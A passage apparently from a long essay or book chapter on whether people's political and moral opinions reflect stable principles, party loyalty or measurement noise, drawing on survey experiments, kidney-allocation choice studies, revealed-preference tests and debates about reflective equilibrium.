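Converse took unstable opinions as a sign that they weren't based on deeper values. He reported that about 65% of voters stayed on the same side of an issue from one interview to the next, and he expected 90% of members of Congress to do so. Many political scientists have since treated stable opinions as principled ones.

Dias tested this assumption with 21,243 people in a German panel and 1,321 in a Dutch one. He called an opinion principled if it fitted the person's basic values, for example if someone who cares about people unlike themselves wants the Netherlands to make asylum easier to get. In the Dutch panel, 84 percent of principled opinions were on the same side at the next interview, compared with 71 percent of the others. But agreement with the person's party mattered more. In the German panel, it made an opinion 22 to 26 percentage points more likely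 to stay on the same side. Fitting the person's values added less than 7 points when the person disagreed with their party and about 2 when they agreed. The pattern was similar among the most educated people, the most politically interested, and those who held the relevant value most strongly.

Dias concludes that stable opinions seem to come more from copying a party than from applying values. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, whose American study he cites, found an even larger difference. Answers in successive interviews correlated at nearly 0.8 among people who agreed with their party, but at below 0.2 among those who knowingly disagreed with it.

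Random error could produce a good part of this without any imitation. Suppose 80 percent of a party's supporters favour a policy and nobody ever changes their mind, but in each interview everyone has a 15 percent chance of giving the opposite of their real view, through a slip or a misread question. Then 82 percent of the answers that agree with the party will be the same in the next interview, but only 56 percent of the answers that disagree will be, because many of those were mistakes by people who really agreed. That gap of 26 points is about as large as the one in Germany, even though nobody in the example copied the party. With a 65 percent majority, the gap would be 11 points. Error would also produce a gap between opinions that fit people's values and opinions that don't, but a smaller one if values predict opinions less well than party does. Dias's statistical controls, such as how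 extreme the first answer was, would not fully remove this effect. His results show that party is the better guide to which opinions will last, but they are weaker evidence that people copied those opinions from their party.

His measure also depends on researchers' judgment about which opinion a value requires. Dias points out that a principled opinion sometimes ought to change. A German who cares about security might favour more defence spending until the government has raised it a lot, and then think it is enough. He also concedes that people may have chosen their party because of values the surveys did not measure.

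### When details and arguments get through

John Bullock (2011) thought earlier experiments had made voters seem more obedient to their parties than they are, because people rarely know much about the policies they are asked about. In two experiments, he gave participants information about a policy as well as the parties' positions on it. The information influenced their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did, and those positions did not seem to stop them from thinking about the policy.

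Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and reported the results in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The messages persuaded these participants about as well as they persuaded the others. This result is the largest challenge to the idea that party loyalty makes people dismiss unwelcome arguments. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the result.

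Cohen's finding can still be true, since Tappin and colleagues also found that learning the leader's position changed people's attitudes. A Republican who hears that Trump opposes a policy may become less favourable to it, and a good argument for the policy may then partly reverse the change. David Rand describes partisans as treating the leader's position and the argument as separate evidence and combining them. In the experiment, though, the leaders' positions came without the reasons and talking points that partisan media usually supply, so arguments may have less effect outside it. According to *Updating amidst Disagreement*, partisans who know their own party's view still consider the other party's when they can rate a policy on a scale.

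NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports the newest experiment, by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. People relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Instructions to reflect had not helped the philosophers who judged the boxcar cases either. Thinking harder may not help people unless they also have new information.

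### Following a party as a shortcut

Someone who follows her party may still be acting on her values. A nurse who cares about poor families has no time to read a welfare bill. If she knows that Democrats have usually voted for the help she favours, she can sensibly take their support as evidence that the bill provides it. A study of Californians voting on several complicated proposals to reform car insurance found that this kind of shortcut can work well (Lupia 1994). Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much as well-informed voters did.

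The defence works less well for Cohen's students, who had the plans in front of them. They could still have trusted their party to know something the report left out, but a liberal who uses her party as a guide to helping the poor should become suspicious when it backs $250 a month and no food stamps. The students rated that plan slightly higher than the generous one with the same Democratic backing. The shortcut also depends on people having chosen their party for its values. If Lenz is right that many people pick a candidate because of the economy and then adopt his policies, those policies are a poor guide to what they valued beforehand. And Barber and Pope's conservatives followed Trump towards liberal policies as well as conservative ones, which is hard to explain if they were using him to find conservative policies.

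Even when the shortcut is sensible, it limits what a researcher can learn. The nurse's support for the bill shows that she trusts Democrats on welfare. The researcher would have to ask her about the bill's contents to find out whether she would still want it if Republicans had written it.

### How much party explains, and for whom

How much party influences people's positions depends on what else they know. For an unfamiliar policy, a party label backed by politicians' arguments moved Cohen's students by more than two points on a seven-point scale, enough to reverse their usual preferences. A label on its own moved them by about one point. When people have clear information or hear a good argument, party becomes one influence among several. Party probably explains least about basic values, more about political principles such as limited government, and most about positions on particular bills.

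Strong partisans follow their party more than others do, but the role of knowledge is less clear. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow Trump, whereas Cohen found that students who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as those who knew little. In surveys on letting states decide particular policies, party differences came mainly from the people most likely to have heard their leaders' views. Experiments and surveys probably differ partly because an experiment tells everyone where the party stands, which is news mostly to people who pay little attention. In an ordinary survey, attentive partisans already know the party's position, so their answers reflect it more, while inattentive voters may look independent only because they haven't heard it yet.

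An opinion that goes against a person's own party is much better evidence of a principle if she gives it again months later, knowing that her party disagrees. Party loyalty can't explain such opinions, but many of them change by the next interview.

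## Telling inconsistency from noise

People misread questions, tick the wrong box and sometimes answer before they have made up their minds. Researchers call such random error noise. It can lead a voter with a settled principle to give opposite answers in two surveys, and a researcher who takes both answers at face value will conclude that she has no principle.

Suppose a survey respondent firmly believes that states should run their own schools but has a 15 percent chance of giving the opposite answer each time she is asked. If she is asked twice, her answers will differ if exactly one of them misstates her belief. Since that could be either answer, the probability is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5 percent. In a country of people like her, about a quarter of the public would seem to change their minds between two surveys although nobody had.

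Noise alone could explain why 35 percent of Converse's voters changed sides between interviews, if everyone had a fixed view and a 23 percent chance of misreporting it each time. About as many would change sides if 30 percent of voters always gave the same answer and the other 70 percent answered at random. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Many interviews could be, because in the first case everyone would give their usual answer about 77 percent of the time, while in the second some people would never change and the rest would give each answer about half the time.

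### Averaging several questions

A question's reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. If nobody's view changes and the errors are independent, it equals the correlation between the answers people give on two occasions. Take a question with a reliability of 0.6, so that 0.6 of the variation is real and 0.4 is error. If a researcher averages five such questions about the same attitude, the real part stays at 0.6, but the errors partly cancel and shrink to a fifth of their size, 0.08. The reliability of the average is then 0.6 / 0.68, or about 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of questions *k*, each with reliability *r*:

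reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For five questions, this is (5 × 0.6) / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 3 / 3.4 ≈ 0.88. Ten questions would raise it only to 0.94.

Noise also makes opinions seem less connected than they are. If two questions each have a reliability of 0.4, the correlation between the answers will be only 0.4 times the correlation between the underlying opinions. A real correlation of 0.58 would then be measured as 0.23, which is the average Converse found among the public on domestic issues. He may therefore have underestimated how well ordinary people's opinions fit together, especially in comparison with politicians' opinions if politicians answer more carefully.

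Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, applied this reasoning to Converse's results. When they averaged people's answers to many questions on a broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, the preferences they found were well structured and stable. Averaging more questions made the preferences more stable, sometimes almost as stable as party loyalty. Converse's voters seem to have had opinions that were more stable than their answers to single questions suggested.

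Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) point out that this argument applies at least to broad "issue domains". A voter can lean steadily towards more government spending and still have no settled view on any particular bill. Her average could also be stable because she copied her positions from her party. A researcher who wants to know how someone applies a principle to one hard case can't find out by averaging in easier ones.

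### Noise has no direction

In the example with a 15 percent error rate, 12.75 percent of people would switch from yes to no and another 12.75 percent from no to yes. This holds however many people really favour each side, because the mistaken answer is as likely to come first as second. Noise therefore leaves the overall percentages roughly unchanged. But in a partisan reversal, most of the people who change their answer switch to the one that helps their party.

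Suppose a researcher interviews 1,000 Democrats before and after a Republican becomes president. Between the interviews, 200 of them switch to favouring states' power and 110 switch away from it. If all 310 switches were noise, about 155 people should switch each way, and either number would seldom differ from that by more than about 18. Noise alone therefore can't explain this result, and roughly 90 people or more must really have moved towards favouring states' power. This comparison, called McNemar's test, doesn't show why they moved. If Republicans moved the other way at the same time, partisanship would be the most likely reason. If both parties moved the same way, the cause was probably something that affected people's views in general.

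Noise also makes real shifts look smaller. With a 15 percent error rate, a change in people's real views shows up at only 70 percent of its size. Goldberg and colleagues found a three-point difference in support for states' power between periods in and out of the White House. At that error rate, the real difference could be just over four points, which is still small.

Noise shifts answers in one direction when a researcher selects people by their first answer. People who said yes by mistake are likely to say no next time, so a group chosen for saying yes will drift towards no even if nobody changes their mind. Grouping people by party avoids this.

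### Asking for the same verdict twice

The same problem arises with verdicts on moral dilemmas. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked 122 adults to judge dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The dilemmas resembled the boxcar cases. The utilitarian answer was to sacrifice something valuable to prevent a greater loss. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, 130 and 327 people made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to influence such answers, and differences between individuals were again robust.

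This is good evidence that some people are more utilitarian than others. But a correlation only measures whether people keep their places relative to each other. If new wording made everyone equally less willing to sacrifice one person for five, the correlation would be perfect even though many verdicts had flipped.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in which 288 participants, nearly all British, rated six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 percent switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not. The average was 14 percent, which an error rate of about 8 percent per answer could produce without anyone changing their mind. Those who switched moved 3.6 points on average, so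 they were not hovering near the middle of the scale.

Some people who changed their verdicts might have had good reasons. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third session. A considered change should last, but people who had changed their verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16 percent said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most of the changes seem to have had no reason that people could report.

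Single dilemmas in this study also had an average correlation of 0.66 between sessions. This is a better result than Helzer's earlier 0.66, which was for an average of five yes-or-no answers, because averaging should partly cancel errors. If all five dilemmas measured the same attitude, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of only about 0.28 for each answer. We may therefore learn very little about a person's general outlook from a single yes-or-no verdict.

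However, attitudes tend to withstand direct challenges when people see them as moral, as Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*. Someone can resist arguments against their view on abortion for years and still waver over a lifeboat dilemma, where both options seem wrong.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, hours they could work after the transplant, and weight. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make them harder to recognise.

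The 52 people who answered at least half of the questions chose the patient they each usually favored at least 99 percent of the time in the three easy pairs, and 86 to 88 percent of the time in the three hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The choices split 53 to 47.

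A figure of 86 percent overstates how consistent people were, because the lowest possible score is 50 percent: nobody can choose their usual patient less than half the time. The spread of the scores implies that two answers from the same person to a hard pair would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. On the hard pairs, some people always chose the same patient and a few chose almost at random, but many were in between. Neither of the simple explanations of Converse's figure would fit these people.

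Haste doesn't explain the wavering. On the hard pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Nor does the sheer number of details, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five. What did predict wavering was how close the call was for that particular person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people give each feature a weight and add the weights up into a score for each patient:

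log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. With a gap of 2, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring patient is 88 percent, and with a gap of 4 it is 98 percent. Among the hard pairs, the estimated gap correlated with stability at 0.43. So a person could apply the same weights throughout and still look inconsistent when two patients had nearly equal scores. She might also be indifferent between them, in which case switching would not violate any principle.

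The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But the single-session models were less precise, because each was fitted to only about 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of a person's sessions. When the researchers simulated choosers who always followed a fixed rule, the models of their separate sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. Real people therefore fell about nine points short of perfectly consistent choosers, and the difference between agreement with oneself and agreement with others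 is probably larger than the 6.2 points measured.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a similar design, analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Their choices were less stable when the decision was close, when they relied on many features and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to answer.

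Random noise could explain these patterns, although Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than that. Noise can be larger in some cases than in others, and the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights predicts that people will change their answers most often when the options are nearly equal. Timing is a better test of real change, because noise should make answers differ as much after two days as after a week, whereas changes of mind should build up. Models fitted to sessions further apart did agree less, but the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12. Over a week or so, most of the instability looks like noise, with a little real change.

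Some people seem to have changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues measured the stability of each participant's answers and of the models fitted to their sessions, then split participants at the median on each measure. The 147 who were more stable on both relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the choices alone. Among the 153 who were less stable on both, the weights in the fitted models kept shifting from session to session, which is a problem for anyone training a model on their answers.

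### Choices that fit one ranking

Economists can test for consistency without repeating a question, by checking whether a single stable ranking of the options could explain all of a person's choices. If someone chooses option A when she could have afforded option B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If B would also have left her with money to spare, she reveals that she likes A strictly more, assuming she prefers more to less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if one or more choices imply that A is at least as good as B, no other choice implies that B is strictly better than A.

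A hypothetical buyer with a budget of 12 chooses twice how many units of some benefit to buy for herself and for a stranger. The prices change between the two choices.

| Price for herself and the stranger | Her choice | Cost of 4 for herself, 4 for the stranger | Cost of 5 for herself, 2 for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 12 | 12 |

At the first prices she chose 4 and 4 over 5 and 2, even though 5 and 2 would have left 3 unspent, so she must strictly prefer 4 and 4. At the second prices she chose 5 and 2 although she could just afford 4 and 4, so she must like 5 and 2 at least as much. No single ranking can produce both choices. But the violation is marginal. If she had first bought 4.02 and 3.99, that bundle would have cost 12.03 at the second prices, slightly more than she had, and her choices would not have contradicted each other.

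Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test with real money. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student, under eight or eleven combinations of budget and price. Eighteen students violated at least one of the axioms tested, mostly in the marginal way just described, and only three had serious violations. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random failed with eight budgets and 95 percent failed with eleven.

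Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to choices between lives. Their 1,745 participants read about a war that one country is certain to win. That country can end the war sooner by bombing civilians, which saves a larger number of soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians the country should sacrifice in 21 scenarios with different numbers at stake. They then repeated the task with a change in who took part in the war willingly, for example with civilians who supported the war instead of opposing it.

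In each version of the story, 71 to 78 percent of people never violated GARP, while simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Anyone who always spares every civilian or always saves the most lives passes automatically, so the people who sometimes chose a compromise are a better test. Of these, 58 to 64 percent had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip. In the version where neither side was willing, 76 percent of these simulated people had seven violations or fewer, compared with 94 percent of the real participants.

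These people look much steadier than the ones choosing kidney patients, but their task was easier because they were trading off only two quantities, whereas each kidney patient had five or eight features. The GARP test also covered only their answers within one version of the story. It doesn't measure whether they would have made the same trade-offs a week later.

### Coherent choices and stated principles

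Passing GARP shows that a person's choices fit some stable ranking, but it puts almost no limit on what that ranking is. Among Andreoni and Miller's students, 40 kept everything for themselves, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person would get more from them. All three patterns pass. A student who praised equality and then kept every token would also count as consistent, because the test uses only her choices.

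The test also doesn't detect a change in whose interests count. In the war scenarios, people valued civilians' lives more highly relative to soldiers' lives when the soldiers had volunteered. This distinction is reasonable, and most people applied it coherently. But someone who valued civilians' lives less when the civilians came from a country she disliked could also pass, if each version of the story mentioned only one country. A researcher would still have to change who benefits to detect this, as Uhlmann and colleagues did.

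People can also make coherent trade-offs without reasoning from a principle. Guzmán and colleagues asked participants for what they *felt* was right, and attribute the results to an unconscious system that weighs moral considerations against each other. They see this as a challenge to the psychologist Joshua Greene's model, which explains dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional reaction against harming people and a calculation of costs and benefits. Greene replied that his model doesn't rule out compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the model still can't explain compromises that satisfy the axioms.

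To test a stated principle, a researcher has to work out what it implies for each case. "Never kill civilians" implies sparing all of them in every war scenario, and "save as many lives as possible" implies sacrificing all of them. Only 367 of the 1,745 participants gave the same extreme answer throughout both versions. The others did not follow either principle without exception, though they may have followed a more complicated rule, such as one that takes consent into account.

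Keswani and colleagues' study of choices between kidney patients is another reason not to assume that consistent people can describe their own rule. After the last session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers had relied on few features but tended to credit more, so their ratings matched their choices slightly worse than other people's did. The difference was barely significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, there was no sign that the most consistent people knew their own principles best.

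## What to do when a principle and a judgment conflict

Some real conflicts will remain after a researcher has allowed for slips and misread questions. A woman might say that physical contact makes no moral difference, yet always condemn pushing a man off a bridge more harshly than dropping him through a trapdoor. She can change her verdict, change her principle or live with the conflict. Many philosophers would advise her to seek reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together.

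In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman wrote that people give up a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

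### How the adjustment works

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, gives a recipe with five steps. The man who bought the used car could follow it like this:

1. He collects his verdicts. The seller who lied to him about the accident did wrong. His own lie to the next buyer was fine. A friend who lied to keep a birthday party secret did nothing wrong.
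2. He sets aside any verdict he has reason to distrust. He made money from his own lie, so he leaves that one out.
3. He proposes a principle to explain the others, such as that lying is wrong.
4. He looks for conflicts and revises one side. His principle condemns the friend, whom he can't bring himself to blame, so he narrows it. Now he thinks it is wrong to deceive people in ways they would object to if they found out.
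5. He tries new cases and repeats the fourth step until nothing conflicts. The new principle condemns his own lie to the buyer, and he accepts that he did wrong.

Rawls called the verdicts that survive the second step "considered judgments." The handout leaves out verdicts that change over time and those that people reach without knowing the relevant facts, while upset or frightened, with hesitation, or when they stand to gain or lose. A researcher who applied these exclusions strictly would have to discard many of the hard choices between kidney patients, and perhaps much of what partisans think about presidential power.

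Some of the discarded judgments may be worth keeping. Outrage may be a better guide to terrible wrongs than calm reflection. The encyclopedia describes someone on the far right who feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. If he ignores his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. The handout suggests keeping all the judgments and treating the reasons for distrusting some of them as beliefs that can also be revised.

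The recipe leaves open whether to revise the principle or the judgment. Lerner and Leslie (2013) distinguish generalists, who favour the principle by default, from particularists, who favour the judgment about the case. They argue against generalism, partly because people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", even though male ducks don't. Someone who agrees that lying is always wrong may likewise mean only that it is typically wrong, in which case the birthday party example doesn't contradict what they meant. This might explain some of the contradictions Prothro and Grigg found among voters who accepted general statements about democracy and then rejected their applications.

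The car buyer's result is roughly a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person fits principles to existing judgments and makes small corrections. In a wide equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Considering these can change someone's views radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide form, but he doubted that anyone could fully reach it, because nobody can examine every argument.

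The philosopher Norman Daniels added that background theories should have some support of their own. Suppose a man opposes a welfare programme and adopts the principle that people should support themselves. To support the principle, he cites a theory that welfare makes people idle, but he believes the theory only because he dislikes the programme. His views fit together, but the theory gives him no new reason to accept the principle.

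### Extraction and rationalization

The third step of the recipe is principle extraction, so the habit Alexander describes in ordinary people is also part of a respected method. It becomes rationalization when the person won't let the principle change the verdict. Dana, who kept the $20 bill, looked for reasons to support one verdict that benefited her, and stopped once she had some. If she had been seeking equilibrium, she would have tested those reasons on other cases. She might have asked whether a customer may cheat any seller who once sold her wet newspapers. If she thought not, she would have had to drop that reason or explain why her own case was different.

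An observer can't easily tell whether someone would have let a principle overturn a verdict. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, point out that people can read a principle strictly to condemn others and loosely to excuse themselves, or pick whichever of several principles supports their view. They add that people who give a reason, especially to friends or family, often feel they should live up to it later. Uhlmann's students may be an example. The name in the first story seems to have influenced the liberals' principle, but they then applied it to the second man too. A principle that starts as an excuse can become a real constraint, so an observer may learn more about it from the person's next few verdicts than from its origin.

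### Two people with the same instincts

People can follow this method honestly and still reach opposite principles. In his first Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander imagines two men who each care more about their wives than about a random person, and who each give a token amount to help the poor in Africa. Person A dismisses his preference for his wife as noise and concludes from his donation that we must help all people equally. Person B dismisses his donation as noise and concludes from his preference for his wife that we must care most about those closest to us.

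Both men started with the same two verdicts. Each rejected one and now has a principle that fits the other. Since both are now consistent and each gave up one verdict, we can't tell which of them is right by checking for consistency or by counting the verdicts they rejected.

The preference they call noise is stable, not random error. If a researcher asked A about his wife ten times, he would presumably put her first every time, and he may donate just as regularly. He is refusing to endorse one of two stable preferences, and his answers don't determine which one he must reject.

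In Alexander's example, B didn't need to dismiss the donation. He can hold that everyone counts but those closest to him count more, which fits both verdicts because it lets him care most about his family and still give a little to strangers. A can also keep his impartial principle and still put his wife first, if he believes that everyone is better off when people mainly look after their own families, whom they know best. Consistency is therefore again not enough to decide between them.

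Alexander grants that the principles may have effects later, but he thinks they matter much less than the instincts the two men share. A harder case could test this. Suppose each man has $100,000 to leave in his will and his children are already comfortable. A's principle implies that he should spend the money on malaria nets, while B's implies that he should leave it to his children. If both men leave everything to their children, Alexander is probably right. If A buys the nets, his principle has become important, even though he could as easily have adopted B's.

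Rawls accepted that a person's starting point or course of reflection might affect the result. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should retrace their steps and ask who made the better decision where they diverged. A and B diverged when they chose which feeling to dismiss. If both choices still look reasonable, Scanlon would allow that the two views may be equally justified. A researcher who records only A's final principle will miss that he also cares more about his wife, and this may matter a great deal to him when someone acts on his stated values.

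### Punishment and Yellowstone

A and B may not be able to settle the matter by asking where their instincts came from. Alexander's sequel on Slate Star Codex illustrates why with a dialogue. Simplicio wants wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to the harm they did, even if that deters nobody. Sophisticus objects that this desire is left over from an instinct that helped keep communities safe. Simplicio answers that wanting to preserve Yellowstone National Park is also left over from an instinct, one for finding fertile land.

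Sophisticus says that he enjoys Yellowstone, and Simplicio replies that he enjoys seeing murderers get what they deserve. Sophisticus then appeals to reflective equilibrium, arguing that they both value other people's happiness and that for him this outweighs any wish to punish. Simplicio points out that paving over Yellowstone might create jobs and lower housing costs, so preserving it could also make people worse off. Sophisticus distinguishes failing to make people happier from aiming to make them suffer. Simplicio asks whether this distinction rests on the principle that acts are worse than omissions, or on the principle that an act's morality depends on what the person feels while doing it. He considers both useful rules of thumb, but sees no reason why Sophisticus may treat them as fundamental if Simplicio may not do the same with his own rule about punishment.

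Alexander adds that the wish to relieve suffering may have begun as a way to win allies and get help in return. If an evolutionary origin discredits Simplicio's value, it discredits Sophisticus's too. These origins are conjectures, but the argument holds even if they are true, because Simplicio already accepts the account of his wish's origin and still endorses the wish.

Sophisticus has better options than arguing about origins. He could ask whether Simplicio would punish a murderer whose dementia has erased his memory of the crime, or one whom everybody wrongly believes to be dead. Simplicio might find that he doesn't want suffering for its own sake after all. If he said yes to both, they would have found a real disagreement about values.

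### Whether equilibrium only tidies up prejudice

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral judgment is no reason to think it credible. Someone who starts from prejudices and makes them fit together may end up with only a coherent fiction.

Peter Singer applied a similar objection to the boxcar cases. People could push each other to their deaths a million years ago, when human emotions were still evolving, but nobody could kill by diverting a boxcar until the last century or two. Singer thinks this explains why pushing feels so much worse than diverting. He thinks it doesn't matter morally when a way of killing became possible, and concludes that such verdicts should not have a central place in moral theory.

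Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that people can consider Singer's argument as they adjust their views, and those it convinces can give less weight to their reaction to pushing. Singer answers that a method able to accommodate every objection is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts this, but says the method does rule out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another should be left out.

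The defenders' reply is sound but limited, because people can correct only for influences they know about. Nearly everyone Uhlmann's team asked about the lifeboat denied that the man's race affected their answer, and philosophers showed order effects even when they had time to reflect. A researcher could help by telling participants about such results. A liberal who learns that people like her are more willing to sacrifice a man named Chip than one named Tyrone has a reason to check her own verdict, though she won't know whether the name affected it.

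Someone can also be sincerely and thoroughly prejudiced. The encyclopedia describes a person whose commitment to killing at random is unshakable and might survive in equilibrium. Defenders of the method compare this person to a scientist who follows the usual procedures but is so committed to creationism that the findings are unreasonable. Such cases are a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what is right, but less so for someone who wants to know what people value. Rawls said the method could be seen as "a kind of psychology". A psychologist who finds a coherent prejudice may have described the person accurately, but an official would need a further reason to act on that prejudice.

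### When a case contradicts the principle

Few people have worked through their beliefs in the way Rawls recommends, but experiments show how people respond when a single judgment conflicts with a principle they hold. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) used the principle that when people's lives are at stake, one should do "whatever means necessary" to keep as many of them as possible alive. Earlier research had found that most people strongly agree with this principle. Yet most people also think it is wrong to kill one patient for organs that would save five others.

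In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. Half of them read the organ case last, while the others ended with a story that had no moral content. Everyone then rated the principle on an unmarked sliding scale, among unrelated statements included to disguise the purpose. Those who had read the organ case agreed with the principle less. About six hours later, 67 people returned and rated it again, and the difference remained.

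A second experiment with 117 people found the same effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't read the organ case would agree more with the principle about 82 percent of the time. With no effect, this would be 50 percent. After six hours the figure was 80 percent. For participants who rated the principle only after the delay, it was 67 percent, so part of the effect appeared even without a rating straight after the story.

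Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the researchers inferred the change by comparing the groups. Part of the change may also be in how people understood the sentence. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of "whatever means necessary" as including murder. For them, the organ case may have clarified the principle rather than refuted it. Either way, a researcher who asked participants only whether they agreed with the principle would have been misled about what they believed.

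These results apply directly to moral principles, but perhaps only to ones that people hold loosely. Horne and colleagues expect that people with strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed publicly, may instead deny that the case conflicts with the principle. A senator who has defended states' rights for years could easily find a reason to deny the conflict. The change also fits Alexander's view, because people kept the verdict and weakened the principle.

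### When two cases conflict

People can also notice a conflict without stating any principle. Campbell and Kumar call this consistency reasoning, which means treating like cases alike unless there is a morally relevant difference. Suppose a woman thinks it would be wrong to support a system that treated dogs cruelly, but she eats pork from factory farms. A friend points out the similarity. The woman replies that dogs are intelligent, and the friend says pigs are too. She has to find another difference or change one of her verdicts. Parents use the same method when they ask a child who has hit a classmate how he would like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) presents Campbell and Kumar's view as one of the more optimistic responses to evidence that people reason badly, since comparing cases may help people reconcile quick emotional reactions with slower thought.

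Kumar and May think consistency reasoning explains the order effect in the boxcar cases, which would make the effect more reasonable than it seems. But if people were only treating like cases alike, those who first accept diverting the trolley should then accept the push, and most don't. People seem to notice a relevant difference between the cases in one order and overlook it in the other.

Showing people both cases at once removes any effect of order. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) did this with two cases, one where a person diverts the trolley and one where they flip a switch that drops a man in front of it. Most people who see the cases separately approve of the first and disapprove of the second, as the distinction between intended harm and side effects implies. People who considered them together rejected that distinction.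 Some favoured acting in both cases because it saves more lives, and others opposed acting in both because it causes harm.

This is close to what happens to Alexander's two men. People with similar reactions removed the inconsistency in opposite ways, so becoming more consistent may have made them disagree more. They also gave up the one principle that fitted the usual pair of verdicts, a principle that Cushman's participants had mostly failed to put into words. Barak-Corren and colleagues had expected people to look for a principle they could easily state and defend. If they did, showing people a conflict may lead them to drop a distinction they care about because they can't explain it.

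### Arguments that change what people do

People can change their answer to a trolley problem without giving anything up, so Kumar and May also review studies in which arguments influenced real behaviour. In several experiments, people who read a philosophical argument for giving to effective charities pledged slightly more of a possible bonus payment than people who read no moral argument. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for either vegetarianism or charitable giving. Over the following weeks, the students who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals with their meal vouchers, and a later study replicated this result.

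The meal study is the stronger evidence, because both groups studied a moral argument and the researchers tracked purchases rather than opinions. It shows that an argument can change what people do even when they would probably prefer not to change. But the effects are small, and some of these arguments also include vivid details of suffering, so the principle may not account for the whole effect. Studying ethics for a living doesn't seem to make people more likely to give to charity, vote or return library books, with eating less meat the main exception.

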